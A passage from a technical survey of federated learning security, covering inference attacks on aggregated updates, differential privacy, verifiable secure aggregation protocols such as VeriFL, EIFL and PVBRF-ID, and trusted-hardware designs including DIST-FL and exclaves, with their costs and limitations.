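A server can also learn about individual clients while following the protocol, because different clients take part in each round. Suppose three clients send the same values every time. If the first and second add up to 8, the second and third to 11, and the first and third to 9, the values must be 3, 5 and 6. Real updates change from round to round, so the server can only estimate each client's typical contribution.

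Kerkouche and colleagues built PROLIN, a membership inference attack, on this principle. It estimates only the feature of each client's update that best indicates whether the client trained on the target record. The server needs some data similar to the clients' to learn what that feature looks like, and it needs to know which clients took part in each round.

The researchers tested PROLIN on 50 simulated clients that trained small image classifiers for 300 rounds, with ten clients per round. Five of the 50 had the target image. The researchers scored the attack with F1, which combines the share of flagged clients that had the image and the share of clients with the image that the attack flagged. Flagging five clients and getting four right would score 80%. PROLIN's best scores in two of the membership tests were 79% and 86%.

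The attack needed about twice as many rounds as there were clients. It became less accurate with more clients or more data per client, since one image then has less influence on the sum. The clients had very little data, in some cases only 25 or 50 images each, so the scores probably overstate the risk for a hospital with thousands of records.

Kerkouche and colleagues note that a client could carry out the same attack if it sees the shared model in every round and knows who took part. This is another reason to hide the list of participants with group signatures.

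Even with secure aggregation, the sum of the updates can reveal training data. *MineGrad* (2026) recovers text from the combined gradients of two users who are fine-tuning a language model. One recovered sentence was about exercising more and eating about 1,200 calories a day. Even if the server can't tell which user wrote a sentence, the sentence may contain private information or identify the writer.

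### What differential privacy adds and costs

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect what an observer sees. A randomized procedure is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results,

Pr[result from D is in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[result from D′ is in S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger protection. With ε = 0.1, including a record can make any result at most about 11% more likely, apart from the small allowance δ. This limits membership inference directly, and it also limits reconstruction, because an attacker who can't tell whether a record was present can't reliably recover it.

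In federated learning, the usual method is to shrink any update longer than a limit c and then add random noise with a standard deviation of σ · c. Who adds the noise depends on whom the clients trust:

- In central differential privacy, the server adds it, after it has already seen the updates.
- In local differential privacy, each client adds the full amount before sending its update.
- In distributed differential privacy, each client adds a share, and secure aggregation ensures that the server sees only the sum with all the shares included.

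The distributed version gives more accurate models than the local one because it adds less noise. If each of M clients adds noise with a standard deviation of σ · c / √(M − 1), the noise in the sum is about as large as the central version requires. With 100 clients, each client adds about a tenth of the full amount, σ · c. If all 100 added the full amount, as in the local version, the noise in the sum would be ten times as large.

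A small share of noise is enough to protect a client only if the other clients honestly add theirs. In the attack by Boenisch and colleagues, the clients under the attacker's control add no noise, so only the target's own small share protects it. The manipulated model also made the same image appear in many parts of the update, and averaging the noisy copies made the image clearer. They conclude that users should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise themselves, but acknowledge that adding this much noise makes the model considerably less accurate.

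Kerkouche and colleagues observe that a consortium of only a few companies often can't offset the effect of noise on accuracy, and that these companies may want to protect more than individual records. The definition above covers one record at a time, so an observer could still learn facts that hold across a client's whole dataset, such as which products a company mostly works on. Protecting all of a client's data would require treating the whole dataset as the unit that may differ between D and D′, which takes more noise.

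### Why a server might need to read updates

Hiding updates from the server also hides malicious ones. A server that can read updates can compare them, reject outliers or take the median of each parameter, all of which limit the damage from clients that try to poison the model.

Lesaignoux and colleagues explain that such a filter is hard to combine with encryption because it has to compare and sort values, which is slow on hidden data. A normal program comparing two numbers can stop at the first digit that differs. A protocol that hides the numbers has to perform the maximum number of steps every time, because stopping early would reveal where they differ. Some systems do filter hidden updates, but Lesaignoux and colleagues found that these rarely address a server that manipulates the filtered result.

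The choice between the two depends on whom the participants distrust. Hospitals with a trusted operator may worry more about a compromised member than about the operator reading their updates. Phone users have less reason to trust a company's server, and they can't assess the other participants.

Kerkouche and colleagues show that a server can detect some poisoning using only sums of client updates. They used PROLIN to find clients that reversed their updates or trained the model to make more errors. These clients were easier to identify than clients that had a particular image, because they distorted the entire update. This works only because the sums reveal information about individual clients, so stronger privacy protection would also make poisoners harder to find.

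Detection from sums is also slow and works best in small groups. On two of the three image datasets, PROLIN took 80 to 100 rounds to reach an F1 score of 80%, and poisoned updates kept entering the average during that time. A simpler method identified every client that trained to cause errors when there were 50 clients, but its score fell to 69% with 100 clients and 21% with 200. PROLIN's accuracy declined less. The researchers didn't test backdoor attacks, which are harder to notice.

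## Checking the sum of updates the server cannot read

A server like zkFL's has the opening of every commitment, so it can prove that it added up the openings correctly. With secure aggregation, the server receives only masked updates and can't read the individual ones, so it doesn't have the openings needed for this proof. The clients have to supply the evidence about the sum instead.

### Masks that cancel

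In the earlier example of secure aggregation, three clients each hid a single number (3, 5 and 6). A real update needs a random number for every parameter, but clients don't have to send one another millions of them. Instead, each pair of clients runs a key agreement, in which each client combines its own secret key with the other's public key to get the same secret number. Both then use this number as the short seed for a pseudorandom generator (PRG), which stretches it into the pair's mask, a list of random-looking numbers as long as the update.

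With the private mask included, the message from client i is

p_i = v_i + PRG(b_i) + Σ_{j > i} PRG(k_ij) − Σ_{j < i} PRG(k_ij)

where v_i is the update, b_i is the seed of the private mask, and k_ij is the seed that clients i and j have in common. Each PRG(k_ij) appears in two messages with opposite signs, so it cancels in the sum. The private masks remain until enough clients release their shares of the seeds b_i, which they do only after learning whose messages are in the sum.

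With or without masks, a client's own update is consistent with any total the server announces. The server can change the result without reading an update, because adding 1 to any masked message adds 1 to the total.

*Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (Zhou, 2026) describes VerifyNet (Xu et al., 2020) as the first protocol to address this problem. VerifyNet requires the server to return a proof along with the sum. Its drawback is the amount of extra data. In Korneev and Ramon's comparison, the verification data each client sends and receives grows with the number of parameters, and the server's grows with the number of both parameters and clients.

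### Hashes that add up

VeriFL, which Xiaojie Guo and others published soon after VerifyNet, needs only a short hash from each client. Ordinary hash functions scramble their input, so the hash of a sum has no useful relation to the hashes of its parts. VeriFL uses a linearly homomorphic hash instead. For an update with parameters w₁ to w_d, a standard version is

H(w) = g₁^w₁ · g₂^w₂ · … · g_d^w_d

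where g₁ to g_d are fixed public elements of a group like the one behind Pedersen commitments. Guo (2022), in *Fixing Issues and Achieving Maliciously Secure Verifiable Aggregation in "VeriFL"*, defines the two properties that matter. Combining the hashes of two updates gives the hash of their sum, and nobody can feasibly find two different updates with the same hash.

In outline, the original protocol adds these steps to secure aggregation:

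1. Each client hashes its update and commits to the hash. It also gives the other clients shares of the secret values, in case it drops out.
2. The server adds the masked updates, removes the remaining masks and returns the sum.
3. The clients reveal their hashes and check them against the commitments.
4. Each client multiplies the hashes and compares the product with the hash of the returned sum.

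Committing to the hashes first keeps them secret until the server has announced the sum, and it prevents anyone from choosing a hash to fit that sum.

Suppose two clients have the two-parameter updates (3, 2) and (5, 7), with g₁ = 4, g₂ = 9 and hashes computed modulo 23. The first client's hash is 4^3 · 9^2 = 9, and the second's is 4^5 · 9^7 = 2. Their product is 18. If the server returns the correct sum, (8, 9), its hash is 4^8 · 9^9, which is also 18. If it returns (9, 9), the hash is 3 and the check fails. The arithmetic is the same as in the earlier Pedersen example, except that the second exponent is now a parameter instead of a random number.

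### Checking several rounds at once

Computing such a hash takes one exponentiation per parameter. Liao, Li and Wang (2026), in *EIFL*, timed five schemes and found that VeriFL took the longest to verify a sum, which they attribute to its elliptic-curve hashing. To reduce this work, VeriFL lets clients save the results of several rounds and check them together.

Clients usually do this by combining the rounds with random weights. Suppose the sums in two rounds are (8, 9) and (2, 4), and the clients' hashes multiply to 18 and 4. With weights 1 and 2, the combined sum is (12, 17), or (1, 6) modulo 11, the size of the toy group. Its hash is 4^1 · 9^6, which leaves 12. The client compares this with 18^1 · 4^2, which also leaves 12. The client hashes one vector instead of two, and would still hash only one for 50 rounds. The weights have to be unpredictable. With equal weights, for example, an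 error of +1 in one round would cancel an error of −1 in another.

Korneev and Ramon estimate that the part of a client's checking work that depends on model size shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds. Each client still has to hash its own update every round.

The disadvantage is that clients find out late. In the formal definition that Guo uses, a dishonest server can deliver a false sum in any round of the batch, and the clients learn at the end only that something was wrong. By then they may have trained on a false model for many rounds, so a longer batch saves more computation but puts more training at risk.

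LightVeriFL (Buyukates and others, 2024) also checks rounds in batches. *Repurposing Backdoors for Good* (Qin, Yang and Tang, 2026) credits it with a new way of masking the hashes that allows the combined hash to be recovered in one step and reduces the server's work. This requires more coordination between clients. *Verifiability and Privacy in Federated Learning through Context-Hiding Multi-Key Homomorphic Authenticators* (Bottoni, Zizzo and colleagues, 2025) points out that the clients must share their commitments with one another before sending them to the server.

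### What a revealed hash gives away

In May 2022, the VeriFL researchers found a flaw in their security proof, with help from Jinhyun So. Guo described it that August in a paper on the Cryptology ePrint Archive. Commitments hide the hashes while the server adds up the updates, but the clients must reveal the hashes for the check. The hash function uses no randomness, so a given update always produces the same hash. Anyone who suspects that a client sent one of a few possible updates can hash each candidate and see which matches the revealed hash.

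In the small example, suppose an observer has narrowed the first client's update down to (3, 2), which hashes to 9, or (3, 3), which hashes to 12. When the client reveals the hash 9, the observer learns that the update is (3, 2).

The leak matters when an update has only a few plausible values (low entropy). An update with millions of finely varying parameters is normally hard to guess in full, so the practical risk is probably greatest for very small or heavily compressed updates. But the proof was supposed to cover every possible update.

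A Pedersen commitment of 9 would not have confirmed anything, because its randomness allows the same commitment to contain different numbers. It could contain 3 with randomness 2, or 4 with randomness 6, since 4^4 · 9^6 also leaves a remainder of 9.

Guo repaired VeriFL by having clients hash their masked updates. A masked update looks random, so an observer has no short list of candidates to try. The clients can then check only the masked sum, which changes the order of the steps:

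1. Each client commits to the secrets behind its masks and gives the other clients shares of them.
2. It sends the server its masked update and the hash of that masked update, with a signature on the hash.
3. The server adds the masked updates and sends everyone the masked sum, along with all the hashes and signatures.
4. The clients verify the signatures and sign a list of what they received, to make sure that they all have the same information.
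5. They open the commitments to the mask secrets and remove the masks from the sum.

The commitments in the first step prevent dishonest clients from changing their contributions after seeing the result. The repaired protocol remains secure even if the server colludes with some clients, as long as the number of colluding clients is below both t and 2t − N, where N is the total number of clients and t is the number needed to recover a secret. With 100 clients and t = 70, it remains secure with up to 39 colluding clients.

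According to Guo, the repair preserves VeriFL's main advantage, which is that most of the data is the masked update each client sends and the masked sum it receives. The protocol doesn't prevent poisoning or inferences from a correct sum. A dishonest client could also submit values large enough to make the sum wrap around, unless the clients add range proofs.

### Signatures that add up

Bottoni and colleagues replace the revealed hashes with homomorphic authenticators. As with the homomorphic signatures in SVFL, the server combines several clients' authenticators into one for the sum of their updates. The clients check this combined authenticator, so they never need to see one another's hashes.

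A trusted party first generates public parameters, after which it can go offline. Each client then creates its keys and posts its identity and public key on a bulletin board. A round has four steps:

1. The client arranges its update in columns, for example ten columns of 100,000 parameters each. It masks every parameter and computes an authenticator for each column as it was before masking.
2. The server adds the masked columns, which cancels the masks, and combines the authenticators for each column.
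3. It sends the clients the sum and the combined authenticators.
4. Each client checks the authenticators against the public keys of the clients that took part, then divides the sum by their number.

If the server adds an error to the sum, the combined authenticator no longer matches. The server also can't authenticate an invented update, because it has no secret key that matches a public key on the board. The clients need to know who took part so they can pick the right public keys, but the published steps don't cover how they learn this.

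The scheme has a property called context hiding, which Bottoni and colleagues say provides "some measure of input privacy". They cite Schabhüser and others, who invented the authenticators, for the proof. Their own argument for privacy against a curious server covers only the masked data, although the server also receives authenticators computed from the unmasked columns. They don't discuss guessing attacks on low-entropy updates.

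Each authenticator takes up 0.28 KB however long its column is, so ten of them add only 2.8 KB to an update with ten million parameters. In tests on a virtual machine with 32 processor cores, a client took 2.8 seconds to authenticate a million parameters. The server combined the authenticators of 1,000 clients in about 15 milliseconds, and a client verified the result in about 10 milliseconds. Verification was 280 times as fast as authentication, which is surprising because both have to cover all million parameters. The paper doesn't explain the difference. The timings leave out the masking.

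Bottoni and colleagues also measured how rounding a model's parameters affects its accuracy. Rounding to two decimal places reduced accuracy on the CIFAR images from 79% to 10%. With four decimal places, accuracy was as good as in ordinary training. They used four decimal places for the timings.

### Testing the sum with a random vector

A check that needs less computation multiplies each parameter by a test number and adds the results. Take the updates (3, 2) and (5, 7) again, with the test vector (2, 5). The first client gets 2 · 3 + 5 · 2 = 16 and the second gets 2 · 5 + 5 · 7 = 45, for a total of 61. The correct sum, (8, 9), also gives 2 · 8 + 5 · 9 = 61. This takes only one multiplication per parameter, but anyone who knows the test vector can easily find a false sum that passes, such as (13, 7), which also gives 61.

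VerSA, an earlier protocol by Hahn and others, has all clients share a test vector that they keep secret from the server. Liao and colleagues criticize this because a single leak would let the server forge results. In their protocol, EIFL, clients generate the test vector only after the server has committed to a result. The server returns the masked sum, and each client hashes it to get the seed for the vector. Because a different sum would produce a different vector, Liao and colleagues argue that a false sum has a negligible chance of passing.

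Each client then calculates its test value, masks and signs it, and sends it to the others through the server. Finally, the clients exchange encrypted information for removing the masks and unmask the sum themselves, so the server never sees the new model. This may matter to companies that plan to sell the model.

EIFL assumes that clients follow the protocol and don't help the server cheat. With 100 clients in a group and 100,000 parameters, the steps for checking the sum took about 0.17 of the almost 9 seconds each client spent, and added about 8 KB to roughly 940 KB of data. Generating and removing masks took most of the time. Accuracy fell slightly, from 0.790 to 0.782 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.991 to 0.974 on handwritten characters, mainly because the protocol rounds parameters to 16 bits.

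Liao and colleagues also found that EIFL ran faster than VerSA and VOSA in their tests. Zhou notes that researchers have since published flaws in both VerSA and VOSA. Those flaws are another reason to prefer a newer design.

### Splitting each update between two servers

Clients do not need masks if two servers share the work. In *PVBRF-ID* (Aljumaily, Allami and colleagues, 2026), the clients are oilfield sites that train a shared system for detecting network intrusions. The company's security center could run one server and a contractor the other. Each site splits its update into a random share and the remainder, so either share alone reveals nothing about the update.

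For each share, the site makes a vector Pedersen commitment:

Com(s; ρ) = g₁^s₁ · g₂^s₂ · … · g_d^s_d · h^ρ

This commitment is the hash from VeriFL multiplied by a random factor, so it has the same additive property but can't be used to confirm guesses. A site posts only two commitments per round, whatever the size of the model. The protocol by Lesaignoux and colleagues would need 2,320 from each client for a model with 2,319 parameters, the size used in the PVBRF-ID experiments.

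The site posts both commitments on a public bulletin board and privately sends each server one share and its randomness. Each server checks that these match the commitment. After the servers decide which updates to accept, each one adds up its shares of those updates and the accompanying randomness, and publishes both totals. Anyone can then multiply the commitments for the accepted sites and compare the product with a commitment computed from the published totals.

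The table shows the first server's shares for two sites whose one-parameter updates are 3 and 5. It uses the toy group, so shares and randomness are modulo 11 and commitments are modulo 23.

| | Site 1 | Site 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Update | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| Share for the second server | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Share for the first server | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Randomness for the first server | 1 | 4 | 5 |
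| Commitment for the first server | 2 | 18 | 13 |

The first server publishes the totals 2 and 5. A verifier computes 4^2 · 9^5, which leaves 13 and matches the product of the two commitments. The same check on the second server's totals confirms the 6, so the sum of the updates is 2 + 6 = 8. If the first server left out site 2 but still listed it as accepted, it would publish 9 and 1, which give a commitment of 2 instead of 13.

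Each server also publishes the list of accepted sites and a Merkle root, a single hash that summarizes all the commitments. Sites use the root to confirm that their commitments are included. Verifiers check that both servers published the same list.

### What the PVBRF-ID audit does not certify

The audit shows that the servers correctly added the updates they accepted. It doesn't show that they accepted the right ones.

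The servers accept an update if it isn't too long and doesn't point too far away from a reference update, which they compute from a small set of trusted data. They run both tests on the shares, without reconstructing the update, and learn one bit per site, which tells them whether to accept or reject it. Aljumaily and colleagues acknowledge that a server could deviate during the tests and change a decision. Both servers would then publish the same wrong bit, the commitments would match the totals, and the audit would pass. In their threat model, they write that the audit would detect an altered bit, but in their description of the audit and their discussion, they say it would not.

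They rule out this kind of cheating by assuming that both servers follow the protocol during the tests. To remove the assumption, they suggest adding either authentication codes to the shares or a zero-knowledge proof for each decision. Lesaignoux and colleagues already have such proofs, but their server reads the updates in plaintext.

Aljumaily and colleagues had ten simulated sites train a model to recognize normal traffic and 14 types of attack. They scored it by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all 15 classes, which is at most 1. Without attackers, PVBRF-ID scored 0.708 and FedAvg 0.706. When two sites reversed and enlarged their updates, FedAvg fell to 0.091, while PVBRF-ID stayed at 0.696. The filter didn't stop backdoors, because backdoor updates are small and point in the expected direction. Without further measures, the backdoor attack succeeded almost every time.

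Privacy depends on the servers not combining their shares. The researchers tried to infer which types of traffic each site had seen. Their estimates had a correlation of 0.81 with the truth when they used plaintext updates, 0 when they used one server's shares, and 0.81 again when they combined both servers' shares. They write that non-collusion is an assumption of the protocol, "not a result".

The servers and sites exchanged 1.72 MiB per round, about 19 times the upload in FedAvg. Checking the openings took 8.1 seconds per round, and the audit took 0.8 seconds. Aljumaily and colleagues call these times upper bounds, but measured them using a toy 512-bit group that they say is not secure. A larger group of the same type would take longer. The prototype also lacks some of the cryptography. It simulates the final comparison in each test and the proofs that parameters lie in the allowed range,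 and it relies on a trusted dealer to supply random numbers to the servers.

### Other ways to divide trust between servers

Zhou also uses two servers that don't collude, but allows for either one cheating. One server adds up the updates, and the other supplies the evidence for checking the sum. The second server shares a secret key with each client, and both can generate the same random share from it, so the client uploads only the other share. The upload is therefore about as large as a plaintext update, while a site in PVBRF-ID uploads eight times as much as in FedAvg.

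The check uses a secret test vector, as in VerSA. Each client computes a single number, called a tag, from its update and the vector, and splits the tag between the servers too. Clients later download the model from one server and the tag for the sum from the other. Neither server knows the test vector or sees the new model. For an update with 20,000 parameters, a client needed 18 milliseconds to prepare its messages and 9.5 milliseconds to verify the result.

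All clients know the test vector, so the check works only if none of them helps a server. Zhou accepts this limit but notes that the other clients' updates stay private even if a client does help. To keep the servers independent, Zhou suggests using competing cloud providers or servers in different countries, with conflicting interests and legal contracts to discourage collusion.

*PRoVeFL* allows more than two servers and requires only one of them to be honest. The servers jointly create a key that clients use to encrypt their updates. Decryption requires all the servers, so the honest one can refuse to decrypt if the others' work fails its checks. The design uses a commitment of the form g^u for each parameter u, without Pedersen's random factor. The paper's privacy argument relies on the difficulty of computing discrete logarithms.

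With 100 clients, 100,000 parameters, two servers and a simple limit on the size of updates, each client needed 0.18 seconds and sent 10 MB, and each server needed 1.5 seconds. More complex filters required far more communication. One that compares every pair of updates required 26 GB with 200 clients. *PRoVeFL* gives the number of operations for the checks between servers, but no separate timings.

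### Dropouts and round numbers

Masks make a protocol sensitive to dropouts because clients have to stay online to help remove the masks. In the two-server designs, clients send everything at once and can then disconnect. The table shows how each design handles missing clients and anything in its specification that could tie a message to one round.

| Design | Clients that drop out | Link to the current round |
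|---|---|---|
| Repaired VeriFL | Others recover their mask secrets, if at least t clients remain | Signatures cover the number of the round within the batch |
| Homomorphic authenticators | Left as a possible extension | None mentioned |
| EIFL | Others subtract their masked updates from the sum | One-time signing keys, but no round number |
| PVBRF-ID | No separate step, but sites aren't needed after submitting | No round number in the commitments or the audit equation |
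| Two servers with tags | Servers add only the updates for which both received a message | Round number goes into every share and tag |
| PRoVeFL | Clients aren't needed after submitting, but every server is | New random mask and new base g for the commitments in every round |

EIFL's method can require sending a lot of extra data. If a client drops out after sending its masked update but before sending its test value, the server has to forward the whole masked update to all the other clients. The extra data therefore grows with both the size of the model and the number of such dropouts.

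The reasons for including round-specific values also differ. Zhou uses the round number to generate fresh random values, and proves from this that a server learns no more by comparing rounds than from each one separately. The new mask in *PRoVeFL* likewise prevents servers from accumulating information about a client. Both arguments are about privacy rather than replay, which is an integrity problem.

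Of these designs, only the repaired VeriFL includes a round number in what clients sign. Clients include it when they sign their public keys, their commitments and the hashes of their masked updates, and other clients check it before continuing. Rounds are numbered from 1 within each batch, and these signed messages contain no separate identifier for the batch.

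## Trusted hardware and the replay of saved state

The two-server designs keep updates private only if the servers don't combine their shares. Other designs need just one server but rely on its hardware. The server averages the updates inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the computer that even the operating system can't read or alter, so the server's operator can't see the updates.

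Intel's SGX protects a single program, while AMD's SEV-SNP and Intel's TDX protect an entire virtual machine. Researchers often call all three "enclaves". Asad, McClurg and Woodhead explain in *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026) that AMD's processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with a key that the operator's software never receives, and that the hardware detects tampering.

### How attestation replaces a proof of the sum

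Clients need evidence that the server really uses an enclave and that the right code runs in it. The processor supplies this evidence, called an attestation. It hashes the enclave's contents at startup to get a measurement, m, and signs it. Rizzini and colleagues write this as

m = H(code ‖ configuration ‖ initial state)

q = Sign(sk, m ‖ nonce ‖ user data)

where ‖ joins pieces of data and sk is a private key that belongs to the hardware. The code in the enclave supplies the user data, which can be the hash of an encryption key. In outline, clients can use an attestation as follows:

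1. The client sends the enclave a nonce.
2. The enclave generates a key pair and returns the public key, along with an attestation that covers the nonce and a hash of this key.
3. The client checks the signature against the chip maker's certificates, and compares the measurement with that of the agreed averaging code. It also checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
4. The client encrypts its update so that only the enclave can read it.
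5. The enclave decrypts the updates, averages them and releases only the new model.

Correct code running on intact hardware correctly averages the updates it receives, so nobody has to prove the arithmetic. An AMD attestation report is about 1 KB regardless of model size, while zkFL needs a commitment for every parameter.

The measurement identifies the code but doesn't show that the code is correct, so someone still has to review it. The measurement also covers only the enclave's initial state. Asad and colleagues note that it leaves out anything the virtual machine loads after startup.

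### What clients have to trust

An enclave shifts much of clients' trust from the server's operator to the chip maker. Clients rely on AMD or Intel to build chips without backdoors, protect the root keys and write firmware without exploitable flaws.

They also rely on whoever houses the machine not to attack it physically. Asad and colleagues point out that in the cloud, this is usually the same company that runs the untrusted software. If a federated learning operator houses the server itself, clients have to trust that operator with the hardware. *TEE Anchor* (2026) notes that closely guarded data centers are more resistant, because the best-known recent attacks require someone to install a device in the machine.

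TEE.fail and Battering RAM, two attacks on trusted hardware made public in 2025, extract secrets with a device placed between the memory modules and their slots. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) presents a device that makes the processor read old data as if it were new. Memory encryption in SEV-SNP, TDX and the server version of SGX keeps data confidential but doesn't verify that it is current. On TDX, the researchers could also forge attestations.

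Other attacks need only software. *Mior* (2026) lets a malicious operator read and change protected memory on SEV-SNP or forge attestations, and *SKYFALL* leaks data from AMD's protected virtual machines. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret behind attestation keys on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, which also makes it possible to forge attestations.

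Even a genuine attestation may not show where a client's data is going. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar found that attackers can divert an attested connection to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

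### A fresh nonce and an old state

Enclaves have another limitation, which an operator can exploit without breaking the hardware. An enclave loses its memory when it restarts, so it must save its state, such as the current model and round number, on ordinary storage. It encrypts the state first, which is called sealing. But the operator controls the storage and can return an older copy. *Chimera* (2026) calls this a rollback attack and says that TEEs still don't guarantee that a program resumes from the state in which it stopped, a property called state continuity.

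Suppose an enclave restarts after round 8 and receives the state it sealed after round 6. The old state is authentic and decrypts correctly because the enclave wrote it, but like a replayed client update, it is not fresh.

A client's nonce doesn't reveal that the enclave is using old state. When the client sends a new nonce, the processor signs a new attestation with that nonce and the correct measurement. This prevents the operator from reusing an old attestation, but the enclave is still working from round 6. *RFC 9334*, which describes a general architecture for attestation, also warns that a value in the evidence may be much older than the nonce.

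To show that its state is fresh, a system needs a record that the operator can't roll back along with the state. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025) describes how systems such as Memoir, ROTE, Ariadne and Nimble hash the entire state, combine the hash with a counter that only goes up, and sign the result. An old state then doesn't match the latest count.

### What DIST-FL found

In *DIST-FL*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied what a federated learning operator can do by controlling the inputs and saved state of an enclave that runs the correct code. They found that the operator can bias the model by influencing which clients' updates count in a round. The operator can also make the enclave repeat an aggregation from an old state. Several results for the same round can reveal to the operator individual updates that a single result would hide.

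Wu and colleagues analyzed the designs of five earlier systems and concluded that all five allow biased selection. Four also allow repeated aggregation. The exception is a Google system that already records its state in an append-only ledger. The designers of three systems had assumed an honest-but-curious server, so these attacks were outside their threat model.

### Several enclaves and a shared ledger

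In DIST-FL, several servers each have their own enclaves and jointly keep a ledger that nobody can roll back. With 2f + 1 servers, the design tolerates up to f malicious ones, such as one out of three. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Before training, the servers' enclaves verify one another's attestations. Clients verify the enclaves too and set up encrypted connections to them.
2. In each round, the enclave of one server, the leader, generates a random number and commits it to the ledger. All the enclaves use this number to compute the same list of clients and a new encryption key for the round.
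3. The selected clients train, encrypt their updates with this key, and send them to the servers.
4. The leader tells the other servers which updates it has received. They send any that are missing and confirm that they have done so.
5. Once at least f + 1 servers have confirmed, the leader's enclave aggregates the updates.
6. The leader adds the encrypted result to the ledger, and all the servers read the new model from there.

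The ledger prevents rollback because the servers agree on one random number and one result for each round. An enclave that restarts can recover the current state from the ledger instead of relying on its operator's copy. The ledger is based on Nimble, but DIST-FL saves time by recording only the combined result in it instead of every client's update.

The confirmations prevent the leader from leaving out an update by claiming it never arrived, because at least one of any f + 1 servers is honest. With three servers, two have to confirm.

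Wu and colleagues assume that attackers can't read or alter what happens inside an enclave, and they don't consider side channels. They also assume that honest clients and servers can reach one another within a bounded time. The servers must be independent in practice, since an operator that controls most of them would exceed the limit of f.

The paper suggests ways to speed up the protocol that weaken these protections. For example, the leader can aggregate before the others have sent the missing updates, but it may then omit some of them. Servers can also postpone verification for several rounds, which leaves private data at risk in the meantime.

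### How DIST-FL performed

Wu and colleagues tested DIST-FL on 50 cloud machines with SGX, spread across data centers in three cities. Each had two virtual processor cores and 4 GB of memory. The machines simulated up to 3,400 clients, of which at most 50 took part in any round. The table shows the training time and the accuracy reached.

| System | Training time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One enclave, without the new protections | 1,210 s | 84.2% |
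| DIST-FL | 2,350 s | 84% |
| Servers agree on every client update | 2,480 s, then stopped | 33% |
| Multi-party computation | 2,097 s, then stopped | 39% |

Multi-party computation lets several servers calculate a result together, without special hardware, from data that none of them can read. Multi-party computation was slightly faster than DIST-FL with a 0.9 MB model, but took about four times as long per round with larger models. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that it offers stronger security because it doesn't depend on enclaves.

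Training with DIST-FL took almost twice as long as with a single enclave, so the paper's claim that it matches a single enclave's performance is true only of accuracy. The largest model in the speed tests was 13.1 MB, or about 3.3 million parameters at four bytes each, which is about a seventh as many as ResNet50 has.

They also tested the protections against a simulated operator. When the operator reduced the number of participating clients on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 72% with a single enclave and 86.6% with DIST-FL. When the operator excluded clients that had a certain type of image, accuracy on that type was 12.5% with a single enclave and 84% with DIST-FL. The 86.6% is the same accuracy listed elsewhere for 1,000 rounds without an attack, although they say the security tests lasted 30 rounds. They don't explain how the two figures could be the same.

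With nine servers, the system continued normally when four non-leader servers crashed, paused for about a second when the leader crashed, and stopped when eight servers crashed.

### Enclaves that keep no secrets

VerifiableFL, also called ExclaveFL, uses trusted hardware only for integrity. Guo, Paverd and colleagues (2024) argue that enclaves have leaked data too often for evidence about training to depend on their secrecy. They instead use exclaves, which protect code and data from changes but let the operator read everything except the key that signs attestations, which stays in a separate security processor.

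The signed record of each task contains hashes of its inputs, code and outputs. If the averaging task combines updates A, B and C into a new model, its record contains the hashes of all three updates and of the new model. An auditor compares the update hashes with the outputs in the clients' records, and the new model's hash with the inputs to the next round of training.

If the server leaves out C, the auditor can see that the link from C's training to the average is missing. If a task uses the output of a much earlier round, the auditor can see that the link spans several rounds. Exclaves don't need to prevent a server from restoring an old state, because the records show which data led to the final model.

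The drawback is that an exclave doesn't hide updates from the server. In the tests, clients added noise to their updates for differential privacy before sending them. Guo and colleagues say that secure aggregation could also provide privacy.

A leak like *SKYFALL* should therefore do less damage to an exclave than to an ordinary enclave. But *Mior* lets an operator change protected memory and forge attestations, which would undermine the integrity that exclaves depend on.

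Exclaves require changes to AMD's proprietary firmware, so the prototype imitates them on ordinary SEV-SNP machines. It keeps the signing key in software on the main processor, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge is less secure than using a separate processor.

Training GPT-2 (124 million parameters) with four clients for ten rounds took 10,721 seconds without any protection and 11,897 seconds with it, an increase of 11%. Across all the models tested, training throughput fell by less than 12%.

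Rizzini and colleagues report 866 seconds per round for evidence of correct training, which includes the training itself. Training without protection took 839 seconds, so the evidence and other protections added about 27 seconds. In a test, auditing artificial records from 100 clients and 1,000 rounds took 19 seconds and 162 MB of storage.

### Costs compared with cryptographic proofs

The next table compares how long servers take to produce evidence that they averaged correctly. It adds two systems from the survey by Rizzini and colleagues. VerifBFL uses a zero-knowledge proof, and a design by Kalapaaking and others averages updates inside SGX enclaves.

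| System | Evidence | Model | Clients | Hardware | Time per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkFL | Proof | ResNet50, 23.5 million parameters | 32 (according to the survey) | NVIDIA Tesla T4 | 55 min |
| Lesaignoux and colleagues | Proof | 1 million parameters | 100 | Large cloud server (estimate) | 2.5 min |
| VerifBFL | Proof | Small digit recognizer | 5 | Intel laptop processor | 2.2 s |
| Kalapaaking and others | Enclaves | VGG16, an image classifier | 40 | Intel Xeon server processor | 2.7 s |
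| VerifiableFL | Exclaves | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 4 | AMD EPYC server processor | 5 s |

Rizzini and colleagues warn that the experiments differ too much for a strict comparison. For example, VerifiableFL's time includes the averaging itself, and the proof by Lesaignoux and colleagues also covers the filtering of updates. Still, VerifiableFL handled a model five times the size of ResNet50 about 660 times as fast as zkFL. Differences in hardware and client numbers are unlikely to explain the whole speed difference.

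A zero-knowledge proof is slower than an attestation, but anyone can check it from public data. An attestation convinces only those who trust the chip maker. Rizzini and colleagues add that the makers' changing certificates complicate audits years later.

Hardware support can also end. Intel plans to phase out SGX in favor of TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Antipov (2026) reports in *Конец эпохи SGX* that Intel has promised security updates until the early 2030s. Wu and colleagues built DIST-FL on SGX but say the design can work with other TEEs.
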